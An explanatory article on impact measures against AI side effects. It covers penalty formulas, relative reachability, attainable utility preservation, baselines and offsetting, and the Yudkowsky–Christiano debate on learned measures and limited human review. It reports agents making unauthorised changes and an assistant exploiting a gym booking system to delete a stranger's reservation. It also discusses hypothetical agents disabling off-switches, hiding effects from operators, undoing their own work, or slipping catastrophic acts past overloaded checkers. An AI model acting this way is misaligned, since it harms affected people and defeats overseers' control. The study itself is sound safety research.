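# Learned impact measures for AI agents: what measure an agent might acquire and how it would generalise

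## Side effects, impact penalties and who defines impact

An impact measure is a rule that assigns a number to how much an action or plan changes the world. AI safety researchers have proposed such measures to guard against side effects, which are changes an AI agent causes that its task did not require. Designers can subtract the number from the agent's score, which favours less disruptive plans, or use it to flag drastic plans for a person to check. They can write the formula themselves or have a machine-learning system fit one to examples, in which case it may be hard to tell what rule the system has learned.

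The standard example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. Carrying the box around the vase takes a little longer than going straight through it. If the designers reward the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The robot need not be malicious or faulty to do this, because it is doing what its designers rewarded.

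Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defined a side effect as a disruption that is unnecessary for the agent's objective. Breaking a vase is a side effect if the robot could easily have gone around it, but breaking eggs to make an omelette is not, because the task requires it. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, applies much the same test to software. It counts an outcome as unintended only if, among other conditions, the user did not ask for it and a careful, competent agent could have finished without it. For example, making a script executable may be part of a request, but letting every user of the machine modify it generally is not.

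Agents built on language models now produce side effects in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The models met the user's goal in 89.2% of 2,211 runs, but 12.8% of those successful runs also included a change the user had not authorised. In one typical case, a model added a comment to an internal incident ticket when the user had only asked for a reply to a customer. Ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked before acting, raised the rate of unauthorised changes, which was 4.1% on unambiguous tasks. The benchmark also counts unauthorised changes whether or not they cause damage, so many may have been harmless. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* (2026) describes a plainly harmful case, in which an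 assistant exploited a flaw in an Australian gym's booking system and erased another customer's booking to benefit its owner.

### Reward, policy and training

Most work on impact measures assumes reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to make decisions by acting in an environment and receiving numerical rewards. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, where a state describes the environment at one moment. The robot might receive ten points for delivering the box and lose a tenth of a point for every step.

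A policy is the agent's rule for acting. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) formally defines it as a mapping from each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the textbook aim as finding a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. Later rewards usually count for somewhat less.

Training produces the policy. At first the agent does not know which actions are rewarded, so it tries different ones, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy towards those that received more reward. The resulting policy scored well during training, but it need not contain a copy of the reward function. Two robots with quite different internal rules can get identical scores in the same rooms.

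The training distribution is the range of situations the training examples came from. If a robot practised in offices, its scores there are evidence about how it will behave in another office, but weaker evidence about how it will behave anywhere else. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of cleaning strategies that work in an office but are dangerous on a factory floor.

### Why a list of bad effects falls short

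Designers can subtract points for breaking the vase, but only if they think of the vase in advance. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every such disruption. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) granted that explicit lists of penalties, or repeated correction of the reward by trial and error, can be enough for an agent in a narrow set of environments. But they argued that these methods take a lot of human input and are unlikely to keep up as environments become more varied.

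When a reward function lists only some of the things people care about, the agent may sacrifice the others to increase its reward. If the function omits the walls, the robot assigns them no value and will accept any amount of damage to them to save one step. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in *Law Informs Code* (2022), explained that a system that optimises a function of only some variables will often push the remaining ones to extreme values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models this mathematically, with the things people care about competing under a shared limit and the agent's objective including only some of them. It proves that, under certain conditions, continued optimisation drives the true value of the outcome arbitrarily low because the agent keeps depleting what its objective omits.

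The list is also value-laden, meaning that its contents depend on what people care about. The room contains an enormous number of variables, from the position of each dust grain to the condition of the vase, and physical or causal facts alone don't determine which few matter. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, adds that a list of forbidden effects works as a blacklist, so it permits whatever it omits. If the agent later gains the ability to affect things that nobody had considered, those things are unprotected by default.

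The office benchmark gives some idea of the work involved. To score the runs automatically, its designers had to specify for every task which object the agent could edit, which fields could change and whether it could notify anyone. They could do this because they had also built the simulated environment for each task, including all its messages, events and tickets. No one has a comparable inventory of a household or a company's live computer systems.

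A general penalty for change is meant to spare designers from listing every side effect the agent should avoid. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explained the reasoning by splitting the ideal reward into two parts. The task part covers what the agent should achieve, and designers can usually anticipate most of it, since the task is why they built the agent. The environment part covers how the agent should treat everything else, whatever its task, and is far easier to get wrong. But people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves (someone put the vase where it is and wants it whole), so penalising large changes is a rough approximation of the environment part.

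The approximation might also carry over between tasks. Knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning, so a penalty that works for one task might work for the other. But the approximation assumes that the present arrangement is mostly good and that a disturbance is more likely to harm than to help. Where that assumption fails, the agent is penalised for making improvements.

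### The general form of an impact penalty

Lindner and colleagues found that most proposals in the literature fit one pattern:

total reward = task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

Here d is the measured change and λ (lambda) is a number, zero or greater, that sets how heavily change counts. Their product is the impact penalty. Subtracting a penalty is less restrictive than imposing a ban. Krakovna and colleagues noted that a rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would stop the cooking robot from breaking eggs, however much its owner wanted the omelette. Under a penalty, an agent can still make a necessary change if the task reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty, but saving a few steps would not justify walking through a vase.

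Designers who use this pattern must make three choices. One is the baseline, the state or course of events against which they measure change. If the baseline is the room as the robot found it, the robot is penalised for every change that happens while it works, including a person moving a chair, which gives it a reason to interfere with that person. According to the literature summary in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the more common baseline is what would have happened if the agent had taken no action.

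The designers must also choose the measure of deviation, d in the formula, which determines what counts as a large difference between two states. Amodei and colleagues observed that a spinning fan is either a constant feature of the room or an endless series of changes, depending on how the designers describe the room. The measure also has to determine how breaking a vase compares with moving a chair.

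The last choice is the strength of the penalty, λ. To illustrate its effect, suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 0.1 points for each step. The direct route, through the vase, takes five steps, and the careful route, around it, takes nine. The measure counts the objects that end up in a different place or condition than if the robot had stood still. That count is one for the careful route (the box) and two for the direct route (the box and the vase).

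| λ | Through the vase | Around the vase | Standing still | Best-scoring choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 0 | Through |
| 0.1 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 0 | Through |
| 1 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 0 | Around |
| 10 | −10.5 | −0.9 | 0 | Standing still |

Any λ between 0.4 and 9.1 gives the behaviour the designers want. Below that range the robot breaks the vase, and above it the robot does nothing, because the penalty for the box's movement is too large. The useful range may be narrower in real tasks. Lindner and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, warned that it can be very small. A designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it in fixed steps might then skip the useful range and go straight from a robot that stands still to one that does damage.

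The same trade-off appears in language-model agents. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents could grant one another favours, some of which risked harming an absent team. Among the favours designed as traps, an explicit penalty for such harm cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The penalty also lowered the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the gain in safety came from helping less. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting λ while the agent operates, rather than fixing it in advance, with a formal guarantee on how often violations occur.

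### Three things called a learned impact measure

In a hand-written measure, the designers fix the formula for d. The measure is still hand-written if the agent has to learn to estimate a quantity in the formula, such as how easily it could return the room to an earlier state. The alternative is to learn the measure itself, which can mean three different things.

A learned impact measure can mean a penalty function that an algorithm fits to data and that designers then use as they would a hand-written one. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) learns a penalty for side effects from people's feedback on an agent whose original reward was incomplete. Amodei and colleagues had earlier suggested training such a function across many tasks and keeping its parameters separate from those for the task itself, so that a new robot could reuse the penalty for a different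 task. For the box-carrying robot, people might rate a few thousand recorded crossings of the room, and a model would learn to assign a high number to those that end in broken china. The model's output takes the place of d in the formula.

A second possibility is an objection predictor, a model that estimates whether a person, if asked, would call a given change problematic. Paul Christiano suggested this to Eliezer Yudkowsky in an exchange on Arbital about whether designers should write the measure by hand. The model predicts people's opinions, and the size of a change is only one clue to them. It could learn that people mind a small crack in an heirloom more than they mind someone moving a large heap of cardboard. Designers can use its output to rule out a plan or to make the agent stop and ask.

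"Learned impact measure" can also refer to a measure the agent acquires in training. Suppose the designers apply some penalty throughout training and end up with a robot that reliably walks around vases. The rule about change that now governs its choices may differ from the designers' penalty. The robot may avoid breaking things, avoid anything made of china, or keep half a metre away from pedestals. In the training rooms, all three rules produce the same path. The designers have no separate function that would score a plan by the robot's rule, so they have to infer the rule from its behaviour or internal workings. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes a case of this kind. Small language models that had learned to ask before irreversible actions tied the habit to the names of particular tools, and lost much of it when the tools were new.

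An agent can acquire a measure of impact no matter who wrote the penalty. A hand-written formula used during training only influences the policy, and it may play no further part once training ends. It keeps a direct role only if the designers go on using it, for instance to score each plan before the agent carries it out. The same is true of a fitted penalty function or an objection predictor.

Two questions follow. The first is whether designers should write their own formula, fit a penalty function to data, train an objection predictor, or train an agent to be careful without any separate measure. The second is what the result does in situations unlike its training. The surroundings may change, as when the robot moves from an office with vases to a factory with valves. The agent's option set, meaning all the actions and plans it can find and carry out, may also grow while the surroundings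 stay the same. A robot that could only walk through the vase or around it may later be able to lift it, sell it, or break it and glue it back together so neatly that nobody who looks at it objects.

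## Hand-written penalties for change and what they leave open

Designers who write the formula for d by hand need a definition of change that works in rooms they have never seen. Most later work builds on three proposals. One compares forecasts of the world with and without the agent, another counts the situations the agent can no longer reach, and the third, attainable utility preservation, measures how well the agent could still pursue other goals.

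### A world in which the agent was never switched on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, considered a very powerful AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, which it might pursue by seizing the planet's resources. They gave it the objective u − μR, where u is the task score, R is the impact and μ plays the same role as λ. They bounded u but not R, so that no amount of success at the task could outweigh an enormous impact.

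Their baseline is a world in which the AI never turns on. To give that event a real probability, they imagined sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI forecasts the future twice, once assuming the signal arrived and once assuming it did not, and R measures the difference between the forecasts.

At the level of particles the gap is always large, because any action moves some atoms and the differences spread. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore proposed describing the world by millions or billions of coarse, unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their formulas is:

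R = the largest gap, over all combinations w of the variables' values, between P(w | AI on) and P(w | AI off)

The hope is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of these variables. Using forecasts also avoids penalising the AI for accidents. An AI might serve a fickle voter apricots instead of biscuits and thereby swing a close election. It could not have predicted that result, so its two forecasts would barely differ.

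However, with billions of variables, every exact combination is extremely improbable. The formula would therefore produce a large gap if the AI steered the future to one particular outcome, but it might produce hardly any gap for a harmful change that left the details uncertain. Armstrong and Levinstein offered the formula as one option among several and tested none of them on a working agent.

They also worried that a low-impact AI might be useless. If people can tell that it did anything, the news may spread and influence economic policy or later AI research. Every useful action would then have a large R, and no value of μ would be safe. Their main reply was to exempt the AI's output. The AI sends a message, and R compares the world with one in which a random source happened to send the same message. This blocks other routes of influence but doesn't make the message itself safe.

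Another of their replies uses two AIs to aim a laser at an incoming asteroid. Each AI computes one coordinate and considers only worlds in which the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI's contribution counts as low impact, but when both are on, the laser hits the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is running.

### Counting the states an agent can still reach

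Krakovna and colleagues wrote a measure that a simple agent can compute. They defined the reachability of one state from another as γ^N, where N is the number of steps in the best route and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

The obvious measure is how hard it has become to return to the baseline state, or 1 minus the baseline's reachability. But this equals 1 after any irreversible act, so it treats breaking one vase the same as breaking a hundred. An agent that has to break something for its task would then have no reason to spare anything else. Relative reachability looks at every state instead:

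d = average over all states s of max(0, reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the current state)

Suppose a room contains two vases and γ is 1, so that only irreversible changes count. Each vase is whole or broken, which gives four arrangements, all of them reachable while both vases are whole. Breaking one vase puts two of the four out of reach, so d is 0.5. Breaking both leaves only one, so d is 0.75. The measure rises with the damage, but each further broken vase adds half as much as the one before. In a room with ten vases, breaking the last would add less than 0.001.

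Krakovna and colleagues compared the measures in small grid worlds. In one, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways. Both pushes make the exact starting state unreachable, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Agents with the simple measure took the shortest route, while agents with relative reachability took the longer one.

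The method requires computing how reachable every state is from every other, which is feasible only in very small worlds. It also gives all states equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues noted that people value the reachability of some states much more than others, and suggested learning the weights from human feedback.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. The agent never has to pursue these goals. It estimates how much reward it could collect for each one if it took a given action now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty depends on how far the action shifts those estimates. In the version that averages over goals, it is:

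penalty = λ × average over auxiliary goals of |value attainable after the action − value attainable after doing nothing|

Suppose the box-carrying robot has two auxiliary goals, reaching the window and arranging flowers. If it does nothing, it could still earn 10 for the first and 8 for the second. If it breaks the vase, it could still earn 10 for reaching the window but only 2 for arranging flowers, because it would have to use a jug. The values change by 0 and 6, an average of 3. Suppose also that the shortcut through the vase earns 1 more task reward than going around, and that going around changes neither value. With λ at 0.5, the penalty for breaking the vase is 1.5, which exceeds the extra reward, so the robot goes around. With λ at 0.2, the penalty is 0.6, so the robot breaks the vase.

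The result also depends on the auxiliary goals. If neither involved the vase, the penalty would be zero for any λ. If there were a hundred goals and only flower arranging involved the vase, the average change would be 0.06, and λ would have to exceed about 16.7 to protect the vase.

The formula penalises gains in attainable value as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains with shutdown in mind. An agent that expects its operators to switch it off can attain almost nothing afterwards, so hiding from them would raise its attainable values, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. But counting gains also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

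The designers tested AUP in five small grid worlds and drew the auxiliary goals at random, so they gave the agent no hint about which objects mattered. In the world with the box, as few as five random goals prevented the side effect. Their explanation is that very different goals often depend on the same things, so an action that ruins one tends to ruin many. The full method passed all five tests, but it planned with a perfect model of its world. A version that learned without such a model failed the shutdown test.

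### The SafeLife experiments

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife. This video game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earned reward for building patterns of grey cells in marked areas or for removing red cells. The levels also contained green cells, which did not affect the reward. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with those that would have been there without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern added about 4 points to this side-effect score.

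For the first 100,000 steps of training, the agent moved at random while a neural network called an autoencoder learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. That number became the reward for the only auxiliary goal. Over the next million steps, a second network learned to estimate how much of this reward the agent could still get after each action. The agent then trained on the task for 3.9 million steps with the AUP penalty, as λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

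The researchers compared AUP with a standard agent that had no penalty, averaging over several sets of eight levels and five training runs on each set. On the easiest building task, AUP left 27.8% of the standard agent's side effects. With more green cells in the way, it left 63% and earned less reward than the standard agent. On the removal task, it left about three quarters of the side effects. On the fourth task, which added sources that produced new cells at random, AUP left 39% of the side effects and earned 111% of the standard agent's reward.

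Agents given a simpler penalty, which counted every cell that differed from the start of the level, disturbed fewer green cells than AUP agents on two tasks. On those tasks, green cells stayed in place unless the agent disturbed them, so the penalty closely tracked the score. When new cells appeared at random, agents with this penalty usually earned no reward, because it also counted changes they had not caused.

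Further runs on the easiest task varied the final λ:

| Final λ | Task reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

At 0.1 the agent kept 98% of its reward and caused about half the side effects. At the highest setting it stopped moving.

AUP counts as hand-written because the designers fixed the formula, the comparison with doing nothing and the schedule for λ. But the auxiliary goal and the estimates of what was attainable were both learned, so the penalty was only as good as two trained networks. Using four auxiliary goals instead of one reduced the reward to 9.6 and raised the side-effect score to 3.77, which surprised Turner and colleagues.

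The main experiments also tested agents on the same levels they had trained on. When every episode used a new level, the standard agent scored 5.04 for side effects. AUP with a larger autoencoder scored 3.95 while earning the same reward, a reduction of about a fifth, which is much smaller than the reduction in familiar levels.

### The choice of baseline

Any of these deviation measures can produce bad behaviour if the baseline is wrong. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with a grid world based on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a diner eats the dish that reaches the end of the belt. When the baseline is the starting state, eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change, so agents with relative reachability or AUP penalties took the dish off the belt, although they could have reached their goal just as quickly without touching it.

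When the baseline is inaction from the start, the agent no longer has a reason to interfere, because the diner would have eaten the sushi anyway. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), agents earned extra reward for staying able to do possible later tasks. At first they interfered in every sushi episode. They never interfered once the designers excluded tasks that would have become impossible even if the agent had done nothing. When a neural network estimated the values, the same change cut interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

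But this baseline can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes the result of its own task. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and the agent gets a reward for rescuing it. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it exists. The agent can rescue it, collect the reward and put it back on the belt to break. In experiments, most penalties that counted the rescue as a change produced this behaviour. Arbital's *Low impact* describes a hypothetical AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the annual death rate unchanged.

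Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli replied with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from the present state. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tested with this baseline passed the conveyor-belt test.

A stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects, though. Suppose an agent's only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step it stays switched on, and γ is 0.996. Staying on forever is then worth 250. If the agent can disable its off-switch now or one step later, disabling it now is worth 250 and waiting is worth 249. The penalty is based on this change of 1, although the real consequence is the difference between staying on and shutting down. The fix is to simulate several further steps of inaction after each option. But Lindner and colleagues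 pointed out that a robot that jumps would do nothing about its landing in the simulation, so the penalty would reflect a fall that the robot could easily avoid.

Some offsetting is also desirable. In an example from the 2020 work on future tasks, an agent must open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With a stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended running the baseline from the start of the task, which brings back the risk that an agent will undo its own work.

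They suggested preventing that by rewarding every state in which the task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues replied that a reward large enough to do this might also outweigh the penalty for other damage. They added that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that an agent still collecting reward after finishing has a reason to resist shutdown. They concluded that offsetting remained unsolved. The agent would need to distinguish what it changed while doing the task, such as the open door, from what the task was meant to achieve, such as the intact vase.

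Doing nothing may not be harmless either. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, it soon crashes, and compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car changes very little. Designers could use "keep following the road" as the baseline, but then they have to write a different default for each kind of task. Arbital gives another example, credited to Armstrong, in which two AIs are each ready to take over if the other stops. Each can correctly reason that the outcome would be much the same without it, so each rates its own impact as almost zero, however much the two change together.

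### Freezing the world, and measures that are always at their maximum

The sushi agent interfered because its baseline was the past. A more capable agent might interfere even when its baseline is a forecast of what would have happened without it. Its work disturbs people and the weather, and it can reduce the measured change by forcing both back towards that forecast. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that alters its programmers so that they behave as if it had never acted, or builds a weather-control system so that its later actions will not disturb the weather. No experiment has shown anything this extreme, and a grid-world agent has no such options. But a penalty for change rewards this kind of control if the agent can achieve it easily enough.

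A measure can also fail by giving every action the maximum score. Suppose it counts how many things an action affects, however slightly. Every movement slightly affects everything it can physically reach, so painting a fence and flooding a city get the same count. Subtracting the same number from every plan's score doesn't change how the agent ranks them, so it behaves as if it had no penalty. An agent might not realise this until it had learned more physics, after its designers had finished testing it.

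Chaotic systems make the problem harder to avoid. Any action will eventually change the weather, so a measure based on the positions of air molecules could score deliberately steering a hurricane into a city no higher than walking across a room. If every action except doing nothing gets the maximum score, then, as Lindner and colleagues noted, a λ low enough to let the agent move may no longer deter a disaster.

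Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse variables are one answer, since average temperatures change less than individual molecules do. Lindner and colleagues replied that chaos can affect coarse variables too, and that designers may not control how an advanced system describes the world. They preferred Armstrong and Levinstein's other idea, comparing probabilities instead of two exact courses of events. Random disturbances would then make both forecasts less certain, and only changes the agent could foresee would show up as differences between them. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working implementation. An objection on Arbital is that a rule about foreseeable effects might permit an agent to release a poison as long as it could not tell who would be hurt.

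### Paint all cars pink

Even a measure that avoided all these failures would have a problem, because some large changes are fine and some small ones are not. Lindner and colleagues gave the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and receives a penalty for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Adjusting λ can't correct this, because the formula doesn't include toxicity.

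Arbital poses a harder version of the problem, in which an AI must paint all cars pink with as little other effect as possible. Owners will be startled, talk about it and perhaps book a respray. These effects are acceptable, but using pink nanomachines that keep copying themselves after the cars are covered is not. If a formula can distinguish these two cases only by including what people care about, it loses much of the advantage of penalising change in general.

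A formula that penalises all differences from a world where the AI did not act would fail, because it would count the owners' reactions to their pink cars. Those reactions alter millions of minds and conversations, so the AI would have a reason to stop people from seeing the paint. If the designers exempt whatever follows from the cars being pink, the formula does not penalise the owners' surprise, but it also does not penalise the spread of the nanomachines, which follows from the paint being on the cars.

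Arbital considers exempting from the penalty only the consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. For example, most ways of painting a car lead its owner to notice, but few lead to self-replicating machines. However, someone has to decide how to count the ways, because an AI skilled in nanotechnology might be able to list a million designs of replicating paint and only a few hundred ordinary ones. Arbital also objects that people would want an AI shutting down a nuclear plant to release as little radiation as possible, even if a typical shutdown released some.

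AUP does better because it distinguishes painting cars pink from using paint that consumes the surrounding matter, without any reference to human wishes. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early post on the method, classes painting cars pink as low impact because the agent can still pursue most other goals afterwards. The matter-consuming paint would get a high penalty because it would make many goals unattainable.

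But the separation fails if the details change. AUP measures what the agent can attain, and angry owners might demand that its operators switch it off. The harmless act of noticing would then get a large penalty, and the agent would have a reason to hide the paint. The nanomachines might injure a few bystanders and then stop. If none of the auxiliary goals involved those people, the penalty would be close to zero. Designers could add goals that depend on the bystanders' health, but they would then be writing their own view of what matters into the measure. *Low impact agency* (2023) makes the related criticism that AUP seems to conflate impact with utility, although the two are only correlated.

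None of these formulas separates acceptable from unacceptable consequences in every version of the task. That does not rule out a formula that could, and Arbital leaves the possibility open. But Krakovna, who co-designed relative reachability, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a measure both useful and independent of human values is probably impossible, a point she credited to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Her host, Daniel Filan, had asked how to distinguish changing the weather by accident from deliberately sending a hurricane to a major city without caring more about the second.

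But a measure may need only a small part of human values. *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* argues that people of almost any politics or culture would agree that an agent should not needlessly smash vases and need not worry about convection currents in the air, even if they disagree about what a good world would look like. For the pink cars, the missing information may be little more than that surprise is tolerable but injury is not.

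Designers could list the consequences they accept and penalise everything else. Arbital suggests that such a list might be short for a particular task. It also suggests using the measure only to show operators every large change a plan would cause. Operators would see both the owners' surprise and the spreading paint, and they would reject the paint. The measure would then not have to tell good changes from bad ones, but it would have to catch every change that a person would consider large.

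Some current work on hand-written penalties has narrower aims. *RLVP* (2026) penalises specific actions that a program can check, and pairs each penalty with a reward for the compliant alternative. In five training runs, this cut an agent's destructive actions to a sixth of the level under training on outcomes alone, and the agent issued more productive commands than before. The method avoids the problems of baselines and of measuring change in general, but it protects only against actions that someone has written a rule for.

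## The case for learning the measure and the case against

None of the hand-written formulas passes every version of the pink-cars test, so designers might instead have an agent learn from people which changes they would object to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, argued about this in the comments on Arbital's article *Low impact*. Archived copies omit names and dates, but one speaker mentions editing the article, which Yudkowsky wrote. The other argues as Christiano did under his own name on a related page in March 2016, and the exchange probably dates from about then.

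### What each of them proposed

Yudkowsky's article starts from the idea that "big" may be simpler than "bad". He hoped that having few side effects was a concept with a simple core that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training. An agent that avoided all unnecessary big changes would then avoid the bad ones without needing to know which were bad.

Arbital's article allows that people might train an AI to make minimal-impact plans without being able to define minimal impact, though Yudkowsky found that prospect much more nerve-racking than having a definition. His disagreement with Christiano was therefore mostly about which concept an AI should learn and how well people need to understand the result.

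Christiano objected that the article had compared low impact with "a straw alternative", in which an agent is taught a list of things it must not disturb. He had in mind an agent guided by predictions of what people would object to. Its designers supply information about human judgements and don't have to spell out every prohibition. If the agent predicts badly, it will suspect that people might object to many changes. Christiano thought it could still behave well if it responded sensibly to its uncertainty, for instance by asking.

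Yudkowsky replied that he had never assumed a fixed list. He feared that teaching an AI the whole category of things to avoid would fail. He would worry much less about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-level abilities or better, if a simple, trainable concept covered everything it shouldn't do. But the concept would have to allow a "pivotal act", an intervention large enough to protect humanity from dangerous AI built later. It would also have to hold up when a powerful planner searched for odd cases that the concept misclassified.

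### Christiano's reasons for learning

Christiano said that working out a measure by hand felt like a non-starter, partly because learning had a better record. On a related Arbital page, he gave the example of probabilistic reasoning, which he thought should now be learned rather than hard-coded. His point is stronger a decade later, because today's language-model agents learned most of what they can do from data. But most of that record concerns abilities, where a failure to learn usually leads to a low score and developers try again, whereas a system that hasn't learned restraint may score well until it does damage.

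He also argued that learning fits existing systems, while a hand-written measure seemed to require big changes to how AI is built. Relative reachability, for example, needs a map of every state the agent could reach, which a language model managing someone's email doesn't have. An objection predictor needs only a description of a proposed change to return the chance that someone would object.

Christiano's remaining reason was that low impact seemed unlikely to have a clean theoretical definition, and he pointed to the problems that Yudkowsky's own article listed. The formulas researchers have proposed since then have mostly added new problems to that list.

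He concluded that people working now should look for problems that learning cannot solve and postpone the rest, because later researchers will have better learning systems and cleverer algorithms. Treating impact as a learning problem also replaces a vague philosophical question with a precise one, such as how to get a higher reward in a particular training environment. Once everything was framed as a learning problem, he might support direct work on the parts that proved especially hard and important.

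Yudkowsky doubted that designers could put off safety until AIs were better learners. He expected people to build limited AGIs, because designers would prefer algorithms they understood and would not want to make an AGI so intelligent that they could take all learning for granted. A limited AGI would need a sound concept of impact before it was intelligent enough to work out a subtle one unaided.

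### The dominance argument

Christiano gave a dominance argument for learning, meaning one intended to show that it does at least as well as the alternative however the facts turn out. Suppose an agent can learn which changes are big but not which are important, because importance depends on values. It can still learn that a big change might be important. If 1% of big changes are important, a reasonable learner will predict importance at least as well as a rule that gives every big change a 1% chance of being important. An agent that uses these predictions properly should therefore behave at least as well as one that was first taught a measure of impact and then used it to avoid or flag big changes.

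Suppose, for example, that an important change made without approval does 1,000 units of harm, that asking does 1 unit, and that people always answer correctly. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the chance that a change is important exceeds 0.1%. If 1% of big changes are important, making one without asking does 10 units of harm on average, so the agent should ask. If only one small change in 10,000 is important, making one without asking does 0.1 units on average, so the agent should go ahead. The agent therefore asks about big changes and makes small ones without asking, just as if its designers had given it a measure of impact.

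Anything else the agent learns is a bonus. Suppose a plan involves 1,000 big changes, which have on average a 1% chance of being important. If the agent discovers that half of them, such as moving heaps of cardboard, have only a 0.02% chance, the other half must average 1.98%.

| What the agent does | Questions asked | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 10,000 |
| Asks about every big change | 1,000 | 1,000 |
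| Asks when the predicted chance exceeds 0.1% | 500 | 600 |

The argument depends on people's answers being useful, and Christiano made the same point in a parallel discussion about burritos. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, had asked how an AI could learn to make a safe burrito if none of its examples was labelled as poisonous. Christiano (2016) replied that he felt "hopeless" about the situation where designers just hope that the AI will extend the concept of a burrito to new cases as they intended. He distinguished this from the situation where they have a process they can run, given enough time, to decide whether something is a burrito. An agent that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" could then earn a high reward by making only those, so designers would not need to build in the caution.

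Judging impact means asking a person, who can see the vase in the way when shown a robot's route but may not notice a dangerous step in a chemical process. If people wrongly approved one important change in ten, the cost of asking about all 1,000 big changes would rise from 1,000 to 2,000. A hand-written measure that flags changes for people to review has the same weakness.

### The limits of human attention

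Yudkowsky objected to the suggestion that an uncertain agent can simply ask, because people can check only so much. He imagined ten checkers who could each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day without getting sloppy. Together they can look at 440 items a day, only 40 of them in detail. If the AI notices a catastrophic act but ranks it as the 1,000th most suspicious item, nobody will check it, and it will go ahead as long as the AI is allowed to do anything at all.

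The calculation above assigned a loss of 1 to each question, however many the agent asked. Suppose the agent proposes 2,000 changes a day, each with a 1% chance of being important, so that about 20 are important. If the team checks 440 at random, it will catch four or five of those on average and miss the rest, for an expected loss of about 16,000. Checking everything would reduce the loss to 2,000, but the team can't check that many. The agent could abandon every unchecked change, but it would then give up 78% of its proposals, probably including much of its task.

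If the agent ranked the changes well enough to place all 20 important ones in its top 440, the team would catch every one, provided quick checks were enough. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was picturing a few obvious things to check. Yudkowsky himself expected that any procedure strict enough to catch the disasters would also raise a huge number of false alarms, because the AI would lack the information and mental capacity to tell disasters from harmless changes.

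This objection to relying on questions also applies to hand-written measures. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, already required that a safe measure not raise so many false alarms that no plan counts as low-impact. If a designer's formula flags 2,000 big changes a day, the same ten people have to review them. By Christiano's argument, a predictor that has learned about size should be able to rank changes at least as well as size alone would.

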